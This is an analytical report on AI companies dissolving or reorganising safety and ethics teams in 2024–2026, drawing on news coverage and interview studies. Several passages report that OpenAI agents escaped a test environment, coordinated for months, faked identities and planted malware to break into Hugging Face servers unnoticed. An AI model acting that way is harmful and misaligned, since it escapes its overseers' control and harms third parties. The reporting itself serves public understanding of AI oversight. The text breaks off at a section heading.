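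Mission Alignment had little in common with Superalignment, although TNW calls it the successor and Gizmodo (2026) says more cautiously that it "seems to have been". Superalignment was a technical research team with a claim on a fifth of the company's computing power, while Mission Alignment was a handful of people who spent at least some of their time on communication. Mission Alignment's existence until 2026 therefore doesn't show that OpenAI kept up its work on controlling very capable AI, though other research teams may have done so.

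OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, 16 months after creating it, and moved the members to other parts of the company. A spokesperson said they would do similar work there and described the change as routine restructuring at a fast-growing company. Joshua Achiam, the team's leader, took a new post as "chief futurist", in which he and Jason Pruet, a physicist at OpenAI, were to study how the world would respond to AGI. Achiam resigned in July.

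### The merger of safety and research, July 2026

Four days after Achiam, Johannes Heidecke also announced that he was leaving OpenAI. Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Weng as head of Safety Systems in 2024. His work included training models to follow safety rules and testing them for dangerous capabilities.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whom the company had made vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of Safety Systems under her. Chen wrote that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay a product. The same disagreement arose earlier over the ethics teams at Meta and Microsoft.

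The merger moved Safety Systems without dissolving it, and the team kept its name and its work. Glaese was also OpenAI's head of alignment, according to Gizmodo, so the staff moved under someone already in the field. But TNW noted that OpenAI had already put its safety organisation under a research lead once in the previous two years. A team that changes leaders that often has to keep rebuilding its influence.

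By the middle of August Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had also left, after about a year in the post. OpenAI was losing senior people of every kind, so the three exits are weak evidence of a purge of people who worked on risk. Twelve executives had left in 2026, according to a Business Insider count reported by The Next Web, and the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer announced their departures in the same month. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), which relies partly on a source familiar with the matter, attributed the changes mostly to strategy, as Greg Brockman, the company's president, assembled a leadership team to compete with Anthropic for business customers before a stock market listing. The exits are better evidence of changes in OpenAI's leadership than of changes in the number of people testing its models.

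### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team looked for catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The company's Preparedness Framework sets out thresholds of dangerous capability and what the company must do when a model reaches one. At the highest level, "Critical", OpenAI had committed to pausing development until it had better safeguards.

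In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and assigned the team's work on subjects such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026), adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by 18 August, when The Next Web added the denial to its own article. The Next Web's editors admitted that they should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

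In both accounts, senior people lead the work on each kind of risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI does not deny reorganising, and Brockman defended the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, stayed at OpenAI to work on AI that can improve itself. That is one of the three subjects the spokesperson listed, so he may be one of the research leaders the company meant.

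OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether these people still form a team. OpenAI's spokesperson named an executive in charge of all safety work but nobody in charge of Preparedness, and the last known head of Preparedness had moved to a narrower job. If dissolution means the end of a team as a unit, the published facts fit the Financial Times's account somewhat better than OpenAI's. OpenAI could strengthen its case by naming the team's current head.

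The timing drew as much attention as the change itself. In July OpenAI had disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Calcalist reported that the team ended days after the disclosure, and The Next Web reported that it ended weeks after the attack. Nobody has shown that the incident led to the team's end, and a company planning a listing might have drawn up the new structure well before the incident.

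In August, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused AI training for two weeks and that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is more tentative, citing preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. The episode counts in OpenAI's favour, because somebody there was still testing models against the framework after the July reorganisation, and the company acted on the result.

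The next pause may be harder for OpenAI. Regulators, legislators and reporters were all watching the company in August, which probably made a delay easier to announce than usual. The Next Web also noted that OpenAI had not said who made the decision. If it was Jain or one of the research leaders, the new structure worked under pressure, but if the chief executive made it with the Hugging Face headlines in mind, the pause is little evidence of how well the structure works.

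### Counting the closures

News reports on the end of OpenAI's Preparedness team counted the company's closures differently. The Next Web called it the third safety structure OpenAI had dismantled, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness, and left out Mission Alignment. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* listed all three earlier teams but still called Preparedness the third to disappear in two years, although it was the fourth by that list.

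Nobody disputes that three OpenAI teams (Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment) stopped existing as units between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI denies a fourth closure. This count excludes the July 2026 merger, because Safety Systems survived it, and the break-up of the old trust and safety division, because that happened in 2023 and OpenAI set up new teams to do the work.

| OpenAI team | Its work | Dates | Size | What happened |
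|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI more capable than people | 2023 – May 2024 | No firm count | Both leaders left; remaining members joined other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Until Oct 2024 | No firm count | Leader resigned; part of the work went to the chief economist |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining the company's mission and keeping AGI development in line with it | Sept 2024 – Feb 2026 | Six or seven | Members reassigned; leader became chief futurist, then resigned |
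| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | From 2023; end in July 2026 disputed | No firm count | Subjects divided among senior staff; OpenAI denies disbanding it |
| Safety Systems | Safe release of models | From 2023, still open | No firm count | Moved under the vice-president of research and safety, July 2026 |

A count of closures also leaves out anything that opened in the meantime, such as the Safety Fellowship for outside researchers that OpenAI launched in April 2026. With three closures, the safety staff could still have either grown or halved. Kokotajlo's estimate is the only public figure on the change in staffing, and it stops in August 2024.

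### The dismissals of October 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. It gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, six days inside the company. Critics said METR had too little time and access. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August.

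About a month later, around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company told The Wall Street Journal that the three had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). The Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

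The three fired researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's board and its safety bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee (set up in 2024), as Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported. They wrote that they had worked within the norms of the time and had talked to outside groups "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". They denied being the source of an article in The Information about new OpenAI model designs that would be harder to monitor, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

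Each of them also gave a separate account. Korbak wrote that the head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said someone told him, without details or anything in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced. He had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, and he believed those warnings were the real reason.

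Balesni said OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. His job involved working with other AI companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three researchers "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

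Wang's case seems different. According to the letter, she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email and told an executive. This may be what the company meant by "accessing" information, but neither side has confirmed that.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note saying that an investigation had found clear violations of policy and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that the company forgave mistakes made in good faith. They did agree with the letter that the whole industry needed to commit to keeping advanced models monitorable, and they promised to announce contracts with outside safety assessors within weeks. Korbak had said he was worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, and those contracts are a fair test of whether it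 will.

Most of the information an outsider would need to judge the case is still secret. OpenAI has not published what the researchers shared, with whom, or which rule it says they broke. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. Korbak named METR, but OpenAI has not identified the organisation it was concerned about. It is also unclear whether the company had the same complaint against all three researchers. OpenAI alleges a breach beyond anything in the letter but has not described it, so the researchers can't rebut the allegation and nobody else can check it.

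The two accounts may both be partly true. Someone whose job is to explain an incident to outside investigators will handle sensitive information every day, and could break a written policy while doing the job well, so proof of a breach would not fully settle the dispute. It is harder to know whether OpenAI would have dismissed a product engineer for sharing the same material with a supplier. OpenAI dismissed Izmailov over alleged leaks in 2024, when he was working on reasoning, so it has not done this only to people in safety jobs. But he had come from Superalignment, and a single case is weak evidence.

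The law probably offers the researchers little help. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or the police, or who raise a matter inside their company, but that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations. Korbak might therefore have some protection if OpenAI dismissed him for his internal warnings, but may have none if it dismissed him for what he told METR. Bullock withheld judgement on whether the dismissals were right.

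The three dismissals could affect how the remaining safety staff work, even though they didn't close a team. The dismissed researchers, who are hardly neutral, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI's research leaders instead described daily debates that were "often spirited and highly critical". There is no evidence from people who still work there for either claim. Even so, a researcher who talks to METR as part of the job now knows that three people who dealt with outside groups were dismissed, but not what they did wrong.

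### Google's transfer of the responsibility team

Google moved its responsibility staff into DeepMind in 2024 and moved some of them out again in 2026. In April 2024 it transferred the Responsible AI teams in its research division to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", Google wrote in *Building for our AI future*. It had recently moved other responsibility teams to trust and safety, where it said it was investing more in testing.

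The second move came during a change of leadership. Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in early August 2026 to become chairman, and Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, left with several colleagues to found a company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Later that month The Wall Street Journal reported, from an internal email, that Google would move DeepMind's responsibility team to global affairs, the division that runs lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES dated the wider reorganisation to early September.

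The 90-person AI responsibility team that Google moved out of DeepMind tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. Members told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the teams building Gemini, Google's main family of models, were doing. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind, but Google turned them down, according to Drecksler (2026), in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

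That explanation is reasonable, since Google already had responsibility staff in trust and safety, which was part of global affairs by 2024, and the move put similar teams together. But it is hard to reconcile with the company's reasoning two years earlier. If being close to the models made responsibility teams more effective in 2024, moving them away should make them less effective in 2026, unless Google has found another way to keep them informed. It isn't clear how many of the 90 people who left DeepMind had joined it in 2024.

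In most of the reorganisations so far, staff who disliked a change could look for another post in the company. At Google, some people asked to transfer so they could stay close to the research, but were refused. That leaves them to choose between working on the company's lobbying side and looking for a job elsewhere.

### Meta, xAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has a longer list of safety team closures than Meta, xAI or Anthropic, but its reorganisations are also the best reported, so the list doesn't show that it treats safety staff worse. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023 but still has other safety teams. Without headcounts, outsiders can't tell whether the number of safety staff at Meta, xAI or Anthropic is growing or shrinking.

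Safety staff have moved between Anthropic and OpenAI in both directions. Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, and Scandinaro left Anthropic in February 2026 to run Preparedness at OpenAI. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices and assess its models, according to Nolan. That would add an outside check without changing the number of staff. It may matter more than a hiring announcement, because outside evaluators don't depend on the company for promotion.

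Other developers besides OpenAI also need safety staff. Calcalist noted reports of models from Anthropic and Meta behaving similarly to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Safety researchers have publicly resigned from more than one laboratory, saying they did not want to play a part in the risks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Such resignations can happen even at a company whose safety teams are stable or growing.

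### Two cases and the four tests

The four tests of a real cut, which are staff, authority to delay a launch, access to models and computing power, and budget, can apply to both OpenAI's Preparedness team and Google's responsibility team.

At OpenAI, staff numbers probably changed little, and Scandinaro still works on one of the team's old subjects. It is unclear how much of the specialists' time still goes to catastrophic risk. OpenAI has never published the team's size, so there is no earlier figure to compare with.

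The Preparedness team may not have had much authority to lose. In 2025 OpenAI placed governance of the Preparedness Framework under the Safety Advisory Group, according to Obsolete. Preparedness staff produced the evidence, the group advised on it, and the company's leaders could overrule the group. If that arrangement still holds, the July reorganisation changed who prepares the evidence but not who makes the decision. The August pause fits this reading. The company may have lost a single person whose job was to look at all the catastrophic risks together and who could complain in their own name if the leadership ignored a result.

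OpenAI may plausibly have improved its safety specialists' access to models. Specialists who sit with the people building a model may see it earlier than a separate team would, as Chen promised, but there is no public evidence yet on whether they do. Their budget is not public either. OpenAI's one public commitment of this kind, the 20 per cent for Superalignment, ended with complaints about a shortage of computing power, so outsiders have some reason to want figures this time.

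Google's safety team looks better off in staffing but worse off in access to models. Google transferred about 90 people and their work together, so the team should stay close to full size unless many of them resign. But to test a model for nuclear or biological dangers, the team needs early versions of it, ideally with the filters off, and it now depends on a division it no longer belongs to for them. The staff identified this problem themselves, and they know best how they used to get their information.

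It is harder to say whether the team lost any authority, because nobody outside Google knows whether it could ever stop a launch. The team no longer reports to the managers who want to release Gemini on time, which might make it easier to deliver bad news. But its new managers in global affairs are responsible for presenting the company well to governments, and may not welcome a written finding that a model can help with a chemical weapon. Global affairs presumably controls the team's budget now as well, so lobbying and risk testing would draw on the same division's money.

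## Why do companies break up these teams?

Companies that break up a safety or ethics team often describe the change as an improvement, so it makes sense to check their official reasons against leaked meetings, former staff's accounts and interviews with people who do this work.

Seven explanations have some support: general cost-cutting, pressure to launch products, benefits that nobody can measure, constant reorganisation, the loss of a leader who protected the team, conflict over publication or outside contact, and a sincere belief that specialists work better inside other teams. More than one can apply to the same case, and some explain why a team was weak for years rather than why it closed when it did.

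### Cost-cutting

When revenue falls, managers look for work the company can do without, and a team that sells nothing is an obvious candidate. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, or had done so in the previous three years. The interviews ran from February to July 2023, during the industry's layoffs. One interviewee said the teams' work "really can be wiped out overnight". Another described a company that had laid off a high-level ethics employee and informally asked the interviewee to continue some of the work as a volunteer. Several of the 26 lost their jobs before the study began or after their interviews.

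Cost-cutting is a plausible reason for the layoffs at Twitter and Twitch in 2022 and 2023. It explains Meta's first dissolution less well, because most of the team stayed on the payroll. It explains OpenAI's reorganisation in the summer of 2026 least well, because annualised revenue had passed $40 billion and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI called that change streamlining, according to The Next Web. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and the company had closed its video app, Sora. OpenAI may have wanted to save executives' attention rather than money, since every separate team needs a leader and a say in decisions.

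### Pressure to launch

The most detailed account of how launches crowd out ethics work comes from Ali and colleagues, three researchers at Stanford and one at Google. They identified product launches, performance metrics and reorganisations as three barriers to the work. In 2022 they spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics and compiled a list of people to approach. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics workers, for 30 to 70 minutes each. Four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics, which gave the researchers some idea of how colleagues saw the ethics staff.

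Executives set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Ethics staff often see a product only after engineers have trained the model, when any serious fix would delay the launch. One former ethics worker, whom the researchers call Sam, said nobody was hostile, but the teams told her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

Formal procedures don't always help. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees worked at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but was told "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think" after joining a high-priority project three months before release.

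The best evidence linking launch pressure to a closure is the recording of John Montgomery at Microsoft, because he was the executive in charge and was giving that reason privately to the people affected. The evidence from OpenAI is more circumstantial. Fortune (2024) reported that as safety researchers left in 2024, the company hired a chief financial officer, a chief product officer and a former Meta executive to lead strategic projects.

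Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and concluded that competition weakens ethical oversight without anyone openly rejecting it. But Frimpong chose only companies that had both a public controversy and strong competition, so the study has no comparison company without them. It also relies on one person's coding of public documents, so its findings depend heavily on what happens to leak. Frimpong found conflict less visible at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI, even though the clearest evidence from any of the four is the Montgomery recording from Microsoft.

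*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. This is a count of studies rather than companies, and most of them are based on interviews, so it shows that the complaint is common but not how many companies it applies to.

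The same review also contains evidence against the launch explanation. Since 2023, as competition in generative AI has intensified, researchers have found more specialist ethics jobs, compulsory checklists and internal audits. If competition were enough to break up ethics teams, these jobs should have become rarer. However, five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has an interest in the finding that ethics work has grown, though not in the finding about its low priority.

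A company rushing to launch products has little need to close a team it can ignore, and most of the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed could not delay a launch. Launch pressure better explains closures where the team held something that product groups wanted. The clearest example is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had a claim to 20 per cent of the company's computing power.

### Benefits that nobody can measure

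At many technology companies, each team works towards a "North Star" metric, such as revenue or monthly users, and promotions depend on it. James, an intern whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, had to find evidence that harm linked to a platform would cost the company more than slowing the platform down. He said this was "like predicting the future", and he doesn't think he saw any while he was there. Without that evidence, the company kept putting engagement first.

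Even successful teams struggle to prove their worth. Ahlawat and colleagues report that when an ethics team gets a product changed, it is difficult to estimate the harm avoided. A finance director can see how much the team's salaries cost but not how much the company saved by avoiding a lawsuit.

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) point out in *Owning Ethics* that companies also rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. They interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics at large technology companies or had made it a personal mission. One said that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money".

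Metcalf and colleagues describe three beliefs that shape how the industry handles ethics. The first is meritocracy, the belief that the most talented people are the best judges of a problem. The second is technological solutionism, which treats social problems as engineering problems. The third is market fundamentalism, which trusts customers to reward good products and abandon bad ones. An executive who holds all three has little reason to pay for a separate ethics team, because they expect engineers to judge the risks, a software toolkit to deal with them, and customers to punish any mistakes.

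Many ethics workers respond by calling their work something else. Kate, who had worked at several companies, told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This wins cooperation but weakens the argument for a separate team, because a product manager can reply that quality is already the product team's job.

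The successes of security teams are also things that don't happen, yet companies keep these teams, probably because security failures bring fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Regulation seems to give companies a similar reason to invest in ethics. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often used existing or expected laws to persuade companies to invest in responsible AI.

Companies have also begun to measure some of this work. A few count good documentation towards employees' performance targets, and others have added fairness measures to the software that compares versions of a product. An interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues, "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another." OpenAI's Preparedness team had clear measures because it tested models against published thresholds of dangerous capability, but the company still reorganised it.

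### Constant reorganisation

James had three bosses during his three-month internship. He could not draw on the knowledge of earlier staff, which might have saved him from repeating projects that others had already tried. He blamed a management culture of "constant A/B tests on your personnel and your corporate structure". An A/B test compares two versions of something, such as a web page. Ali and colleagues connect this culture to Agile, a style of software development in which teams split work into small tasks, release often and change direction quickly.

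Even if nobody at a company opposes safety, a team can disappear because the departments around it have changed. OpenAI described the end of Mission Alignment in roughly those terms. As at Meta, the disruption probably harms ethics staff more than engineers, who can still write code under a new manager.

James's story is a single anecdote from an intern. A more serious problem is that technology companies reorganise all kinds of teams, so safety teams should be compared with other teams of similar size and age. If OpenAI's marketing teams also last about 16 months, then ending Mission Alignment after 16 months is not evidence that the company cares little about safety. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

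### Decoupling and "ethics entrepreneurs"

Ali and colleagues use decoupling, the gap between policy and practice, to explain why these barriers persist. The idea comes from sociologists who studied how organisations respond to outside pressure. A school principal, for example, can announce a new teaching policy but is seldom in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

Decoupling takes two forms. Staff may ignore a policy, or they may follow it faithfully but with little effect on the intended result, as when an ethics team tests every model for bias and no product ever changes. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to the second form because its results are hard to measure, the demand for it comes from outside the company, and the company's main business is releasing products.

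Research on decoupling also predicts that organisations in this position will go through repeated waves of reform instead of one lasting change. Since 2020, companies have followed a similar cycle of setting up a team, dissolving it and later announcing another. But Ali and colleagues studied how ethics workers do their jobs, not why teams close, so this similarity suggests the theory may apply here without testing it.

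Workers described as "ethics entrepreneurs" try to change an organisation by persuasion because they have no authority to order changes. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, would find out who had the most influence in a product team before he presented his results. Ayesha, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, needed engineers' help but knew that "you can't ping them too much".

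When the work depends on one person's powers of persuasion, much of it is lost when that person leaves, and that person also bears the risk. Dave started the AI ethics work at one company, then left because he expected to become the whistleblower if a problem appeared near a launch, and he saw no protection for himself. Many interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised backgrounds and mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), a more recent study, reports "ethical fatigue" among people who work with AI. One participant described "talking about values in a space that only measures output".

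Ali and colleagues interviewed only 25 people, 24 of whom had graduate degrees. Some people refused to take part because of confidentiality agreements, so the most secretive firms are probably under-represented. Those firms could be worse places for ethics work or just stricter about contracts. Most interviewees described their own frustrations, and few product managers gave their side. Ahlawat and colleagues reached similar conclusions, but the field is so small that some people may have spoken to both groups.

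### The loss of a protector

Teams without formal power depend on senior people to defend them. Interviewees at several companies told Ahlawat and colleagues that support from particular leaders had brought them staff and money, and that sympathetic executives sometimes sided with them against product managers. When such a leader leaves, the successor inherits the expense of a team that someone else chose to support.

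Companies often break up these teams around the time their leaders leave. OpenAI closed Superalignment in the month its two leaders left, and AGI Readiness when Miles Brundage resigned. Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team later in the year that its head left. Google moved most of its Responsible Innovation team after the team's founder left suddenly.

Other cases fit this explanation less well. Google's Ethical AI team continued after losing both its leaders, and OpenAI's Safety Systems team continued after Lilian Weng and Johannes Heidecke left. Mission Alignment ended while its leader was still at the company. If the Financial Times is right that Preparedness ended, that also happened while its leader was still there.

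It is also hard to tell whether the departure or the reorganisation came first, since a leader who expects a reorganisation may leave because of it. TNW reported that Heidecke left after a restructuring put his team under a research executive. Jan Leike complained that Superalignment had struggled to get computing power while he was still running it, so the team had already lost some of its support before he left. Axios reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, also left in July 2026, the month of the merger, but her reasons are not public.

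### Disputes over publication and outside contact

Managers weigh an internal finding against every other demand on their time, but a published finding can bring in journalists, regulators and customers. Metcalf and colleagues observed that companies don't address the biases their own researchers find in products until someone publicly challenges those products. Contact with outsiders is therefore one of a safety researcher's few sources of influence, and companies have strong reasons to control it, including ordinary ones such as protecting trade secrets.

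This kind of conflict played a part in Gebru's exit from Google. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 also concerned what they had shared and with whom. Brundage, whose job at OpenAI was to advise on readiness for AGI, left partly over limits on publishing. He wrote on his departure that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, according to Obsolete.

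But in most of these disputes, individuals lost their jobs while their teams continued. AGI Readiness is the only team whose closure coincided with a known conflict over publication, and its leader resigned before it closed. At Twitter, staff rushed to publish because they expected the new owner to close the team. Conflict over outside contact explains some dismissals and resignations better than it explains dissolutions. It could still weaken a team that remains open if its members stop talking to outsiders.

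### The case for embedding

Companies may also break up these teams because they sincerely believe specialists are more effective elsewhere. They have some good arguments.

A central team can struggle to find work. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed a former member of a team that had its own engineers, designers and product managers, but owned no product and had to go round the company looking for teams to help. Ethics staff who sit inside a product or engineering group get more information about what is coming, so they can plan for it.

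Early advice is also easier to follow. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had good experiences reviewing products at the design stage, because their suggestions could still change a product's direction. Reviews just before launch led to scrambles and resentment. Gabriel, an ethics worker, thought that very early contact would remove most of the anger.

Mark Chen of OpenAI made a related argument when he merged safety with research in July 2026. He wrote that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them more often, and that this had made safety harder to coordinate than ever before, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). If a new model arrives every few weeks, a separate team that starts work when training ends may never catch up.

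After Superalignment closed, several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the team from the rest of the company might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them" dynamic. The Next Web wrote that a central team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on.

Colleagues can easily treat specialist groups in other fields as somebody else's responsibility too, as the title of *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025) shows. The paper reports interviews with 25 AI practitioners at a large software company about making products usable for disabled people.

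None of this proves that the belief was sincere in a given case. Montgomery told Microsoft's ethics team that it was "evolving", and the company closed it five months later. He may have meant what he said, but the staff had no way to hold him to it.

### The case for independence

In a product group, the manager's bonus or promotion usually depends on the launch. Ali and colleagues found that employees expected their companies to judge them on product metrics, so delaying a release over an ethical problem put their careers at risk. Chen's faster schedule makes this worse, because each delay holds up a larger share of the company's work.

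Embedding also depends on the rest of the group taking an interest. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an effort to improve the responsible AI templates and checklists at one technology organisation, where the bigger problem proved to be "disconnect and resistance" among the staff who were supposed to use them. The evidence is limited, consisting of five formal interviews, observed meetings and informal conversations. Still, a lone specialist may hear the objection in the title from colleagues who would rather keep working on the model.

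Dividing the work by subject is also a problem because some risks span several subjects. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models coordinated over months, faked identities and planted malware, and nobody noticed the breakout for months. A cybersecurity specialist would look at the malware, but the long-term coordination matters just as much to somebody studying loss of control. Each expert might judge one part tolerable, so someone also has to judge whether the combination is. The Next Web's main criticism of the Preparedness reorganisation was that no single team now has the whole picture. OpenAI could answer that Saachi Jain has it, since all the specialists report to her, but she also runs safety for every other kind of model problem.

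Reorganisation can also move final decisions to more senior people. The Information wrote that folding Superalignment into research seemed to put more power directly under Altman. OpenAI's new Safety and Security Committee at first consisted of Altman and three other directors.

### How other fields handle the problem

Large companies, especially banks, have long had to decide where to put people whose job is to find fault, and many use the "three lines" model. Managers who run the business are the first line, specialists in risk and compliance are the second, and internal auditors, who report to the board on whether the other two are working, are the third. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI companies should have this third line, but warns that it adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who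 can recognise bad practice.

To keep auditors independent, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends that they report directly to the board, work apart from both product and safety teams, and have no incentives tied to launching models. It also recommends that staff who move from a safety team into audit wait before checking controls they helped design. By this standard, a separate safety team isn't fully independent either, since it often designs the safeguards that someone else should check.

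This suggests that companies can combine the two arrangements by placing some specialists beside the engineers and having a smaller, separate group judge the result. That requires a second group, and some developers haven't promised even basic oversight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework published by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 0 per cent for having a central risk function and 0 per cent for naming people who can challenge management. The scores cover only the published document, so xAI's practice may be better or worse.

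Experience with security and privacy is mixed. The Next Web reported that many security groups have moved specialists into product teams and called it an improvement, but it named none of them. Ahlawat and colleagues found that companies with mature processes make teams pass central privacy, accessibility and security reviews before release, and that some have added a responsible AI review. Ali and colleagues' interviewees often saw privacy and security as examples to follow.

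Privacy staff have had chief privacy officers, internal audits and their own engineering teams, but they still have limited influence over products. Ahlawat and colleagues cite the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who argues that companies keep privacy staff away from product decisions and reward them for paperwork.

The nearest evidence from aerospace is the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records and found that engineers and managers had together come to accept warning signs as normal through a series of reasonable decisions. Metcalf and colleagues use her work to warn that following procedures can cause the disaster they are meant to prevent. Her finding is also a reason not to rely only on embedded staff, because people who prepare launch after launch together can grow used to the same warnings. But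 it doesn't show that a separate team would have stopped the launch.

None of these fields offers a clean comparison between two similar organisations that put their specialists in different places, and neither does research on responsible AI. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used controlled experiments.

### What would settle the argument

The Next Web proposed judging OpenAI by whether it announces the next pause itself or someone else discovers that one was needed. The outcome is worth watching, but a single event under heavy press attention may not be typical.

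Counting blocked launches over several years would not be enough either, because the number could fall for good or bad reasons. Suppose the testers at Norvane, the invented company, blocked six launches a year as a separate team and only one a year after joining the engineering groups. They may now be fixing faults during training, as supporters of embedding hope, or they may have stopped challenging the colleagues who write their performance reviews.

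If the testers are fixing faults earlier, outside researchers should find fewer serious problems after release that a test before launch could have caught, whereas they should find more if the testers have gone quiet. The company's record of objections would also help distinguish these explanations, especially if it shows when staff raised each one, whether the product changed and who overruled it. Because models change from year to year, the same outside evaluators would need to run comparable tests with the same access before and after a reorganisation.

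Google is well placed to provide this evidence, because it moved responsibility staff closer to the model builders in 2024 and moved some away again in 2026. Researchers could compare the problems outsiders found in Gemini models released before and after each move, but only Google could supply the record of objections.

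## Do companies hire these workers back?

Companies seldom hire back the safety and ethics staff they have lost. Only three people who held senior safety jobs at OpenAI or Twitter have publicly returned to the same company, and none of them is a clear case of a company firing someone, regretting it and taking them back. There is better evidence that companies later hire other people to do some of the same work.

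The word "rehiring" and headlines about a company "bringing back" safety testing can both cover several outcomes. Suppose Norvane, the invented company, laid off all forty of its testers in January. If ten of them accept jobs there again in June, it has rehired ten people. If it sets up a "model assurance" group with forty newcomers, it has re-created the function, but the original forty have gained nothing. It might fill only the head of testing's job by hiring from a rival, which leaves the rival with a vacancy. Or it might pay an agency or buy software to do the testing, and hire nobody.

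### People who came back

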